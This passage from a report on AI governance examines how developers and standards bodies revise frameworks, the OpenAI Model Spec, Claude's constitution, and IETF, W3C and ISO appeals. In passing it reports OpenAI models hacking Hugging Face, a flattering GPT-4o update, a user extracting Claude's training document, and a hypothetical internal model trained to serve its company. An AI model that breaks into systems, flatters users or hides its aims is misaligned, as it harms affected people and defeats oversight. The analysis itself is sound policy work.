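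The dispute over the first version of the code shows why the procedure for writing the next one matters. The first version went through several rounds of drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a group of members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had let text on public transparency be removed late in the process and the provisions on risk be weakened. If they were right, people who had commented on earlier drafts had no chance to object to some of the most important edits.

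Companies now have a regular forum for discussing the code with the AI Office. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* reports that most signatories have joined a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, meant to promote consistent interpretation of the code. The taskforce should help companies apply the code, but it could also give them a head start over civil society groups when the next revision begins.

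### Two documents, one voluntary and one legal

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI sabotage and loss of control, and explains how the company tests models, protects their weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic wrote that its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy". When Anthropic rewrote that policy in February 2026, it listed the compliance framework among the documents it uses to meet requirements in California, New York and the EU.

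Under this arrangement, California can enforce the compliance framework, and Anthropic can change the voluntary policy without triggering any duty under SB 53. But the Act doesn't clearly guarantee that result. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the Responsible Scaling Policy arguably fits this definition. The Attorney General could claim that Anthropic has two frameworks and must comply with both. Anthropic could answer that the Act requires "a" framework and that the company has identified which document that is.

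Even if Anthropic is right, SB 53 still covers some statements in the voluntary policy, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. A company could face a penalty if it claimed in a voluntary policy that it had tested all its models for dangerous abilities when it had not. But a company that sincerely promised to do something in the future and later withdrew the promise may never have said anything false.

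The split therefore lets a company weaken one document without changing the other. If Anthropic's commitment to pause appeared only in the voluntary policy, the company could remove it without giving the state a justification. Anthropic published its reasons anyway, but another company might not. A company could also loosen its compliance framework, publish the required justification and leave its voluntary policy intact. People who read only the better-known voluntary policy might not notice.

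A reasonable argument for having both a voluntary safety policy and a legal framework is that the voluntary policy lets a company aim higher than it can guarantee. If every sentence in a safety policy could lead to a $1 million penalty, lawyers would have good reason to delete the ambitious ones. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows how an unclear sentence can become a legal problem. But outsiders need to know which promises in the voluntary policy are only aims, and a company could easily tell them by marking each commitment that also appears in its legal framework.

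### Can a regulator stop a change?

California's Attorney General can't veto a change to a company's framework. If the company publishes the new text on time with a truthful justification and still covers the ten required subjects, SB 53 offers no obvious way to challenge the change, even if the change is unwise. The state could sue if the company then violated the weaker framework.

The state may also struggle to find out whether companies follow their frameworks. An earlier version of the bill required annual third-party audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but the final Act does not. The Act protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, so the state may depend on them to learn about a breach.

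The EU has stronger powers, but they apply to models, not directly to the wording of frameworks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and have them recalled, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. If a company weakened its framework so much that its model no longer met the AI Act, the Commission could act against the model. The company could, however, start following the new framework without the Commission's approval and before the AI Office had seen it.

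*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) identifies a limit to these powers. Companies still decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these as decisions. A company could therefore become less cautious without editing its framework. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, which would make them visible without dictating them.

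### Enforcement so far

California's largest case concerns OpenAI's conduct more than how it drafted its framework. In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation the next month and subpoenaed the company in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November Bonta sued, accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the department's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The case also concerns deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A ruling could clarify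 how far courts will hold a company to what it tells the public about safety, but it may not settle what "material modification" means.

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. A changelog alone might not reveal such changes. An open letter to EU leaders calls on the Commission to build the capacity to verify the companies' answers.

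The American rules may soon change too. In August 2026 OpenAI said SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. In December Bonta and a state senator introduced a bill to strengthen California's safeguards and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

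The federal government, however, has tried to limit state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could end the duty to justify changes even if California doesn't amend the law.

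## How developers revise specifications of model behaviour

Developers use behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, to train and test their models, so editing one can change a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

Suppose a developer adds a rule that a model must ask before deleting files. People or other AI models grade the model's answers against the new rule, and training makes the answers they grade higher more likely. The new rule doesn't affect the model's behaviour until this training happens, and even then the model may learn something slightly different from what the developer wrote.

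### Who edits OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI released a first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024. The draft drew partly on documentation the company already used, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). The public had two weeks to comment, as Ramirez-Camara (2024) reported in *The Model Spec outlines OpenAI's approach to desired model behavior*.

Each edition has a date instead of a version number. OpenAI keeps the source text in a public repository, with an archive of every edition since the second, of 12 February 2025. Anyone can therefore make a redline between two of those editions. OpenAI also publishes a changelog, but in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* it warned that it would not write a blog post for every update. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise several of the later ones:

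| Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 12 September 2025 | Clearer ranking of rules, principles for AI agents, more helpful refusals, some changes based on public input |
| 27 October 2025 | Guidance on delusions and mania, new section on supporting users' relationships with other people |
| 18 December 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| 18 August 2026 | More on teenagers, handling of false premises, removal of outdated guidance for older models |

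Three of these updates came within 14 weeks, and the notes then list none for eight months. A business that builds on OpenAI's models would struggle to predict when the next update will come.

Any OpenAI employee can propose or comment on a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group from different departments approves the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of employees have contributed wording. The company says real consensus is often possible once people write down the tradeoffs precisely. It doesn't name the approvers or explain what happens when they disagree, and it mentions no role for the board.

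Outsiders can send feedback, publish criticism or take part in a survey. OpenAI also consults people it chooses, and its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) credits expert guidance for the December principles. The company says many changes have come from public feedback, but none of these routes entitles an outsider to an answer.

OpenAI can also change some rules in practice without publishing a new edition. The Model Spec ranks its rules by authority. Nobody can override a "Root" rule in a conversation, but OpenAI can override a "System" rule with a system message, an instruction that users may never see. Until September 2025, the top level was called "Platform" and had the same authority as System. When OpenAI separated the two, most of the firm prohibitions became Root rules, but the rule against erotica and extreme gore became a System rule. OpenAI could therefore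 relax that rule for adults through a system message without changing the published text.

OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. This argument is weaker for rules that OpenAI can override with a system message, though it promises to be transparent about significant adaptations of this kind in its own products, including ChatGPT.

### The 2025 survey on the Model Spec

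OpenAI has also tried to use public opinion to revise its specification of model behaviour. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their views in their native language.

Without reading the Model Spec, each participant reviewed between five and twenty prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and ranked four possible answers to each. OpenAI had generated three of the answers to represent different opinions and taken the fourth from its GPT-4o model. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote criteria for a good answer.

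OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Model Spec, not public approval of the Spec itself. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. That influence could have raised the figure. Choosing contentious prompts could have lowered it, since people would presumably agree more about answers to simple factual questions.

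OpenAI tried two ways of turning the disagreements into proposals. In the first, a model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and tested whether they would bring the rankings closer together. In the second, a researcher drafted the rules, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed, but no researcher could read a million people's explanations this closely.

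Employees then decided which proposals to accept. Two secondary accounts, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), describe the main outcomes:

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clarify which political content is allowed | Adopted | The old wording was ambiguous |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI agreed in principle but wanted more research and work on safeguards |
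| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | It could enable individual political targeting on a large scale |

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for refusing tailored political content. Someone judging a single persuasive letter has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent a different letter to every voter. But participants never got a chance to respond to that argument. The company also didn't show them the final proposals, so it can't be sure it interpreted their views correctly.

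The survey gave the public some input, but OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and made the decisions. OpenAI had also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority. The company admits that relying heavily on automation may weaken the legitimacy of the process, because people find the automated steps harder to interpret. It released the data, so other researchers can check whether they would draw the same conclusions.

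### One political rule before and after

The adopted clarification concerns a rule that prohibits manipulating the political views of particular people or groups and explains what the model may write. The older wording appears in the edition of 11 April (OpenAI, 2025), and the new wording appears in the edition of 27 October (OpenAI, 2025).

| | April 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What is allowed | "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a specific politician, party or campaign | "political content that is crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whatever its topic or subject |
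| Condition | It must not exploit the unique characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them | The same |

The change probably arrived in September, when the release notes attributed several improvements to the survey but did not mention this rule. OpenAI calls a change a "clarification" when participants wanted something its principles already supported but the text was ambiguous. In the April version, "general" could have described either the subject or the audience. The new text makes clear that it describes the audience, so a speech for one named candidate is acceptable if it is meant for everyone.

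The edit may also have narrowed the permission. Suppose a campaign volunteer asks for a leaflet explaining to teachers what a candidate would do for schools. The April wording arguably allowed this, because the leaflet is honest and exploits nobody's weaknesses. The leaflet is harder to defend under the October wording, because teachers are neither an unspecified audience nor a particularly broad one. The rule doesn't clearly prohibit the leaflet, but a cautious model might now refuse to write it. OpenAI could fix this by adding an example about an ordinary leaflet for one profession.

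The October edition also has a new example in which the model criticises "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people as unscientific and harmful. Critiques of pseudoscience were one of the areas of disagreement in the survey, so the survey may have prompted this example too.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published its first constitution for Claude, a list of principles, in May 2023. On 21 January 2026, it replaced the list with a much longer text (Nolan, *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, 2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), one reason was that Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they didn't cover.

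Anthropic's new constitution is 84 pages long and gives Claude the reasons behind the values Anthropic wants it to have. Mor, Abend and colleagues note in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that its primary audience is Claude. OpenAI writes the Model Spec mainly for people, and marks commentary that isn't an instruction to the model.

It is difficult to call any change to Anthropic's constitution for Claude editorial, because Anthropic trains Claude on the document's explanations as well as its rules. Rewriting the reason for a rule could therefore change Claude's behaviour even if the rule stayed the same. A company that follows an ISO standard, by contrast, can ignore an explanatory note. A changelog for the constitution that listed only new and deleted rules would omit changes to the explanations.

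Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is labelled by month and year. Anthropic describes it as the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. This works like what Hart called a rule of recognition, because staff know that the constitution should prevail if an internal guideline conflicts with it. Outsiders can check for conflicts only in the guidelines that Anthropic publishes.

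Anthropic calls its constitution for Claude a "living document" and expects to revise it, according to Storyboard18's *Anthropic updates Claude’s Constitution with sharper focus on ethics and safety*. The company warns that parts of the text may later look misguided or even deeply wrong. The constitution contains no procedure for approving amendments, whereas amending Anthropic's safety framework requires a decision by the board.

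Anthropic's constitution for Claude lists several Claude models among its authors and thanks outside reviewers. Anthropic also asks current models for feedback on the text and hopes to develop more formal ways of doing so. It acknowledges that a model's approval is weak evidence that the constitution is good, because the model was trained on it. Objections are more informative, since training should have made them less likely. A model can also point out contradictions or unclear passages, which editors can check without deciding how much the model's opinion should count.

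As with the Model Spec, nobody outside the company has a vote, and the models that give feedback don't have one either.

### What an open licence allows

Both companies have released their texts under CC0, a legal tool that gives up copyright as far as the law allows. Anyone can copy, edit or sell the texts without permission. A hospital could take the Model Spec, add rules about medical advice and use the result to test chatbots it is considering buying. Researchers can publish marked-up copies, which the bodies that sell standards often don't allow.

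The licence makes it easy to write a rival text, but the hospital's version would have no effect on ChatGPT unless OpenAI adopted it. To make a model follow the new rules reliably, the hospital would probably have to train one, which takes money and expertise that most critics don't have. Claude or ChatGPT users who dislike a revision can complain or switch to another product.

### When the text and the model differ

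OpenAI's edits to its Model Spec may take time to affect its models. The company usually writes the document to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and says its production models do not yet fully reflect the text. Training may lag behind an update or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. A model may also behave well in training but differently in situations its developers didn't foresee. The public version may omit some details, though OpenAI says it is fully consistent with how the company intends its models to behave.

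*SpecEval* (2025), an outside study of whether models follow their developers' published specifications, reports significant gaps. It mentions an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew because the model had become too flattering.

When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and adjusts either the behaviour or the text. Sometimes the text is at fault, for example if a rule leads to unhelpful answers. But a company can also raise its compliance score by editing the rules. Suppose a model follows 90 of 100 rules. If the developer deletes five of the ten it breaks, its score rises from 90% to almost 95%, although the model hasn't changed.

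In February 2025, OpenAI reported that its models followed the Model Spec significantly better than its best system had in May 2024, but said that updates to the rules might explain part of the improvement. In March 2026, it released tests covering as much of the Model Spec as possible and gave a similar warning about judging older models by newer rules. Testing every model against one fixed edition, as well as the current one, would help distinguish better training from rules that are easier to follow.

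Developers can also change a model's behaviour without revising its specification. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe", without announcing a new edition of the Model Spec.

Anthropic promises to disclose how Claude's behaviour differs from what it intends, both in its system cards (the reports on a model's abilities and safety that it publishes at release) and elsewhere. But when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it had not published the text behind the model. A user, Richard Weiss, got the model to reproduce a long description of its values. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution*. Anthropic published the full constitution the following January. Until then, the 2023 principles were the only official description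 the public had of what Opus 4.5 was supposed to do.

Published specifications may not cover every model a company trains. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit its constitution, and OpenAI's Model Spec covers the models behind its products. In the discussion of *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commenter worried that a company could train a more powerful model for internal use on different rules, such as always acting in the company's interest. A good public specification would then offer little reassurance, because the internal model might be doing the company's research or lobbying. If system cards named the exact edition used in training, and companies published similar information about their internal models, outsiders could tell which rules each model was supposed to follow.

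## Appeals, formal objections and forks

OpenAI and Anthropic offer outsiders no appeal when they edit the documents that describe how their models should behave. Formal standards bodies hear appeals, but people who lose one can sometimes fork the specification, which means leaving and continuing it separately. The IETF publishes the appeals it receives and its answers, so outsiders can follow a dispute from start to finish.

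### Who hears an appeal at the IETF

The IETF's process rules, RFC 2026, date from 1996 and still apply while the IETF works on a replacement. A participant can challenge a working group's decision on the grounds that the group didn't adequately consider the participant's views, or that it made a technical choice that seriously endangers the quality of its work. Both kinds of complaint go to the same people in the same order.

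| Level | What they do |
|---|---|
| Working group chair | Discusses the complaint and can involve the rest of the group |
| Area Director, the IESG member who supervises the group | Must attempt to resolve the dispute |
| IESG, the steering group | Reviews the situation and attempts to resolve it in its own way |
| Internet Architecture Board (IAB) | Reviews it again, with the final word on both procedure and technical merit |

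The IAB can annul an IESG decision, but it can't make decisions that belong to the IESG. Only someone who claims that the rules themselves are inadequate can appeal further, to the trustees of the Internet Society. Appellants have two months to appeal after a decision becomes public.

Procedural and technical complaints need different kinds of review. Suppose a participant warns that a new protocol leaks passwords, and the chair declares consensus without anyone replying. A reviewer can confirm from the mailing list archive that nobody replied, without knowing anything about passwords, and the remedy is to send the draft back for discussion. If the group replied but the reply was wrong, the reviewer has to understand the protocol and be willing to overrule the people who designed it.

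Rough consensus makes procedural and technical questions harder to separate, because the chair's decision is partly a technical judgement. An appeals body that wants to avoid ruling on technical questions can only review whether the chair's decision was reasonable.

### The dispute over ML-KEM in TLS

A recent dispute about internet security, not AI, reached the IAB. It concerns TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections between browsers and websites. TLS has long relied on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so someone who records encrypted traffic today might be able to read it later. ML-KEM, which NIST standardised in August 2024, is a method for agreeing on encryption keys and should resist attacks by such a computer. A hybrid connection combines ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker has to break both. The disputed draft describes how to use ML-KEM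 alone.

Daniel J. Bernstein, the cryptographer who coined the term "post-quantum cryptography", has opposed the draft from the start. In *Complaint to IESG regarding a declaration of consensus*, Bernstein (2026) cites a trial that used SIKE, another post-quantum method, on tens of millions of TLS connections. Researchers later found an attack that breaks SIKE's larger keys in 11 seconds. The trial had kept the older encryption as a second layer, so the traffic remained protected against ordinary computers. Bernstein also accuses the US National Security Agency (NSA) of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened cryptography.

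The draft's supporters mostly want to serve customers who must follow NIST's rules, in the United States and elsewhere. Some also argue that one method is simpler than two, and that the older one will add little once quantum computers can break it. Paul Wouters, then the Area Director responsible for the group, rejected the suspicion about the NSA in a review on an IETF (2025) mailing list. Wouters pointed out that ML-KEM came from a public competition in which cryptographers worldwide had examined the candidates for years.

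### 200 days to a ruling

On 1 April 2025, two of the working group's three chairs, Sean Turner and Joseph Salowey, asked whether the group should adopt the draft. Adoption makes a draft the group's own working text but doesn't approve it for publication. The third chair, Deirdre Connolly, had written the draft and stayed out of the decision. Turner and Salowey declared consensus on 15 April, and Bernstein complained the same day.

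Wouters later counted 30 participants, of whom 23 supported adoption, six opposed it and one was ambivalent. Connolly was one of the supporters. The opponents included Rich Salz, who co-wrote the IETF's proposed new process rules.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 April | The chairs stand by their decision and tell Bernstein he can appeal |
| 5 June | Bernstein complains to the two Area Directors for security |
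| 12 June | Wouters declines to process the complaint |
| 12 August | Bernstein appeals to the IESG |
| 1 October | The IESG denies the appeal and gives him 14 days to refile with the Area Directors |
| 6 and 13 October | Bernstein refiles twice, and Wouters refuses both versions |
| 15 October | Bernstein appeals to the IESG again |
| 31 October | The IESG asks Wouters to decide whether the chairs were right |
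| 1 November | Wouters rules that they were |

Arguments about the form of the complaint took up most of the 200 days between the chairs' decision and this ruling. Wouters first objected to Bernstein's email filter, which could require people writing to him to agree that they might have to pay $250. He also objected to a paragraph in which Bernstein refused to let the IETF's administrators post modified versions of his complaints. Anyone who contributes text to the IETF must grant it the right to copy and modify that text.

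The IESG answered in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025). It decided that the email filter was no reason to refuse a complaint, but that Wouters could insist on resolving the conflict over rights first. Bernstein removed the paragraph and refiled. Wouters refused the new version because it did not follow format rules in an IESG statement dated 1 October, the same day as the denial. Bernstein says he could find no announcement of that statement made before he refiled.

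Bernstein's best procedural argument is that an Area Director "shall attempt to resolve the dispute" under RFC 2026, which contains no exception for complaints in the wrong format. The chairs had also announced consensus without explaining how they reached it, which made an appeal harder to write because the rules require a detailed description of the facts. His argument that RFC 2026 requires full consensus is less convincing, since the IETF's rules for working groups expressly accept rough consensus.

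The IESG relied on another part of RFC 2026, which lets whoever decides an appeal choose the procedure. It also defended private discussion among its members, arguing that people speak more frankly and change their minds more easily when nobody is recording them. It published its decisions and reasons, as the rules require. The IESG could also argue that Bernstein caused some of the delay himself, since he might have had a ruling in June if he had deleted one paragraph.

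But the IESG acknowledged that Wouters could have ignored the paragraph and dealt with the complaint. The IESG did so itself when it answered the second appeal, which contained similar text (IESG, 2025). In May 2026 Bernstein appealed about a different draft, on digital signatures, and again included a legal notice that broke the rules. Roman Danyliw, the IETF's chair, explained in *Complaint to ADs and IESG regarding TLS WG chairs* (2026) that the IESG would ignore the notice so that the community had "an available appeal venue". The IESG answered 11 days after Bernstein sent the appeal. It could probably have reached the substance of the 2025 complaint much sooner without giving up any rights.

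The choice of reviewer was another weakness. Wouters had commented on the merits of Bernstein's complaint on 16 April, while it was still with the chairs. The IESG kept him out of both appeals but then gave him the central question to decide, and he answered it within hours. Disputes normally go to the responsible Area Director, but there seems to be no reason why a colleague who hadn't yet taken a position couldn't have decided this one. In the meantime, the chairs, after consulting the Area Director, had restricted Bernstein's posts to the group's list for 30 days for "disruptive behavior". People who run a list need this power, but here the chairs used it on someone who was challenging their own decision.

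Wouters does address the objections in his ruling. Opponents argued that a failsafe adds almost no burden and is better than none. He replied that nobody knows of a basic flaw in ML-KEM, that hybrids add at least some complexity, and that TLS still allows older methods on their own. He concluded that the case against the draft rested largely on "personal opinions of risk and trust". His reply about flaws misses part of the objection, because a failsafe protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. His reply about risk is stronger. Competent engineers can disagree about whether to accept a small burden now to guard against an unlikely disaster, and no appeals body can settle that disagreement by checking the record.

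### Three last calls and an estimate of "7/10"

The chairs then held a first "last call", asking whether the draft was ready to publish. It ended on 26 November 2025, and on 7 December they reported that they did "not have consensus to publish the document as is". According to Bernstein, more people objected and fewer supported the draft than at the adoption stage. He complained that every further call would force the same people to repeat their objections.

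Nadim Kobeissi, another critic, responded to a second call, *WG Last Call* (2026), which ended on 27 February. The third ran from 24 June to 8 July. The repetition favoured the draft's supporters in one respect, since they needed to succeed only once. But a group is supposed to repeat a call after real changes, and Connolly had revised the text in the meantime. At least one earlier critic, Muhammad Usama Sardar, said the new version resolved his technical objections.

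Bernstein had by then appealed the adoption decision to the IAB, which denied his appeal on 30 June. Both sides quoted its answer, and the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters (2026) reproduced in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*. The IAB had found that the Area Director's first description of the adoption call "did not accurately describe the record", though a more precise account followed. It had not found bad faith, or that the chairs had exceeded their discretion. It also stressed that it had not decided that consensus was absent.

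The IAB reviewed whether the chairs' decision was permissible, not whether it would have made the same one. The rules would also have let it consider the technical merits. Its restraint is understandable, since a board that reopened every close decision would soon be running the working groups, but it makes the chairs' judgement very hard to overturn.

On 19 July Salowey declared rough consensus to publish. The consultant Marin Ivezic describes what followed in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026). Supporters outnumbered opponents overall, but Salowey wrote that raw counts alone don't establish rough consensus. He put support at "roughly 7/10" among people who had already been participating or had shown expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, a European Commission official, asked for the numbers and method behind this estimate. Salowey replied the next day that the emails were public,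 that no particular threshold defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would not release further analysis.

The chairs had a good reason to look beyond the raw count, since either side could have recruited supporters who had never read the draft. But they should have explained the fraction they published. Readers can't tell who counted as an expert, or whether the other three in ten opposed the draft or just had no firm view. If all of them were opposed, the draft would have failed ISO's one-quarter test. Readers also can't tell from the figure whether the group had answered the objections.

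Ivezic thinks the group reached a defensible result but should have published its reasoning in enough detail for others to retrace it. A page listing each main objection, the reply, and why the chairs considered the objection answered would have been enough. It would also have made any later appeal easier to decide.

### The outcome after August 2026

In *Last Call* (2026), the IESG asked the whole IETF for final comments on the draft by 13 August, and it has since approved the draft. The IETF's record of Connolly's *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (2026) shows that in early November the eleventh revision was waiting for an editor to prepare it for publication as an RFC.

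The IETF has agreed to publish a description of ML-KEM used on its own, but it hasn't agreed that people should use it that way. The RFC will be Informational, so it won't be an internet standard. In the official list of TLS methods, ML-KEM on its own has an "N" in the column for recommended methods, which means the IETF has made no statement about whether it is suitable. The hybrid method has a "Y". The IESG (2026) approved the hybrid as a Proposed Standard in February, and it became an RFC in August.

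Opponents expect buyers to overlook the difference. The cryptographer Tanja Lange argued that readers will take any RFC as an endorsement, whatever appears in the column. The chairs responded to part of this concern by adding the definition of "N" to the draft. Supporters can point out that identifiers for using ML-KEM alone, and software that used them, already existed. Companies could still have used the method without an RFC, but the IETF would have had no document in which to put its warnings.

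Bernstein won none of these appeals outright, and the decision stayed the same. But the appeals produced a signed ruling with a list of names and reasons, which the chairs had not provided in April 2025, and a finding that an official had described the record inaccurately. Those documents are useful to anyone deciding whether to trust the process.

### The vote on Encrypted Media Extensions

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) settled a comparable dispute by vote in 2017. The dispute was over Encrypted Media Extensions, which let a web page pass protected video to a component that enforces the copyright owner's restrictions, so people can watch services like Netflix in a browser without a separate plug-in. In the United States and many other countries, breaking such restrictions can be illegal even for a legitimate reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that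 belonged to the W3C, worried that companies would use these laws against researchers who found security flaws in the component.

The EFF was willing to accept the specification if W3C members promised not to sue anyone under these laws unless that person had also broken another law, such as by infringing copyright. Many members refused, and in July 2017 the W3C's director, Tim Berners-Lee, approved the specification without the promise. The EFF appealed. Under the W3C's rules, an appeal goes to a vote of the whole membership if 5% of the members support holding one, and enough did.

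In the vote, 108 members supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the specification as a Recommendation, its term for a finished standard, on 18 September. The EFF resigned the same day.

Excluding abstentions, 65.5% voted in favour, a clear majority that would still have failed both tests in an ISO ballot of participating members. The W3C's procedure was clearer than the IETF's in that everyone could see the totals and the rule that applied to them. But supporters did not have to answer the EFF's objection to win. Members could vote yes because they wanted protected video in browsers, without considering what would happen to a researcher threatened with legal action.

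A W3C participant can register a formal objection, with written reasons, which the W3C has to resolve before a document advances. Since 2023, a council of the chief executive and the members of the W3C's Advisory Board and Technical Architecture Group has decided these objections instead of the director. Members can still appeal to a vote of the whole membership.

### Appeals and objections in ISO and European standards

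At ISO and IEC only national bodies can appeal, so a company or a charity has to persuade one to act for it. Under the long-standing rules, a participating member can challenge a committee's action or inaction if it broke the rules or harmed trade, safety, health or the environment. The appeal goes to the parent committee, then to the ISO and IEC management boards and finally to their councils. An appeal about a draft must also raise a question of principle or a threat to the organisations' reputation, so losing a technical argument is not sufficient grounds.

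In 2008 Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Office Open XML, a document format that Microsoft had developed. They objected mainly that ISO and IEC had rushed a very long text through the process. The management boards declined to take the appeals further, and the standard came out that November. The appeals delayed publication by a few months but didn't lead to a new vote.

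At CEN and CENELEC, a national member can take a complaint about a committee to the Technical Board, and then to the Administrative Board. In October 2025, the Technical Boards adopted the shortened approval procedure for AI standards, which allows committees to postpone corrections. This makes some appeals awkward, because a member that thought JTC 21 had wrongly postponed an important correction would first have to complain to the boards that had allowed postponement.

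EU law also allows formal objections to harmonised standards. A member state or the European Parliament can file one with the Commission if it believes that a standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission can then withdraw the standard's reference from the Official Journal or restrict it. Suppose EN 18286 turned out to let companies skip a check that the AI Act requires. A formal objection could be based on that gap, whereas an internal appeal would depend on whether CEN and CENELEC had followed their rules. A successful objection would also have more effect, because companies would lose the presumption of conformity for the part that failed.

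Individuals and campaign groups can't make a formal objection. The association of hospitals that found a faulty accuracy test would have to convince a government or the Parliament to object, and by then companies might have been using the test for a year.

### How browser makers forked HTML

People who lose an argument about a specification can also stop taking part and write their own. The best-known example began in June 2004, at a W3C workshop on web applications. The W3C was working on XHTML 2, a new language for web pages that would have been incompatible with existing pages. The browser makers Mozilla and Opera proposed extending HTML instead, and the workshop voted against it, 14 to 8. Within days, people from Mozilla, Opera and Apple started WHATWG to do the work anyway.

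The W3C began to change course in 2006, when Berners-Lee admitted that trying to get everyone to switch to a stricter language all at once had not worked. The W3C adopted WHATWG's text in 2007 as the starting point for its own new version of HTML, and it gave up on XHTML 2 in 2009.

The fork succeeded because the people who left made the browsers, and a W3C specification that no browser followed would have been of little use. Once the browser makers had added a feature, website owners could use it, and their visitors didn't need to know that there were two standards.

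The split still made extra work for developers, who had to know which version of HTML browsers actually followed. After 2011 W3C and WHATWG increasingly worked separately, and for several years each published a version that differed in places from the other's. In 2019 they agreed, largely on WHATWG's terms, to work on a single text.

The EFF had no such power when it left the W3C. It didn't make a browser, and the main browsers already supported Encrypted Media Extensions, so its departure removed a critic without changing the software. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members can respond to an organisation's decline by leaving or complaining, and if those who care most about quality leave first, the organisation loses the people most likely to complain.

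### When leaving has little effect

The Model Context Protocol is closer to HTML than to Encrypted Media Extensions. Anyone can copy the specification and develop it separately, which somewhat limits the Lead Maintainers' veto power. If they blocked a security fix that most of the large AI companies wanted, those companies could adopt a copy that included it. A small company could fork the specification alone, but its software might then be unable to connect to other tools. A threat to fork is therefore serious only when several important users would leave together.

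A fork is much weaker when the law refers to one particular text. If a group of experts left JTC 21 and wrote a better quality management standard than EN 18286, a company that followed it would gain no presumption of conformity. Most companies would therefore stay with the official standard, and CEN and CENELEC would have little reason to worry about the rival. Appeals and formal objections therefore matter more for harmonised standards than for an open protocol.

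A fork of a behaviour specification, such as the hospital's version of the Model Spec, has just as little effect if one company controls the model. If the developer releases the model's weights, the hospital can retrain a copy to follow its own rules, but others can retrain copies to ignore safety rules altogether.

The power to leave a safety standard also tends to belong to the developers it restricts. They can abandon a voluntary standard they find too strict and set up a looser one through an industry group. Patients, job applicants and others the standard is meant to protect cannot apply pressure by leaving. A standards body that worries about losing its users will therefore feel more pressure to weaken a test than to strengthen it, unless customers or regulators insist on the stricter version.

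## Changing the rules of change

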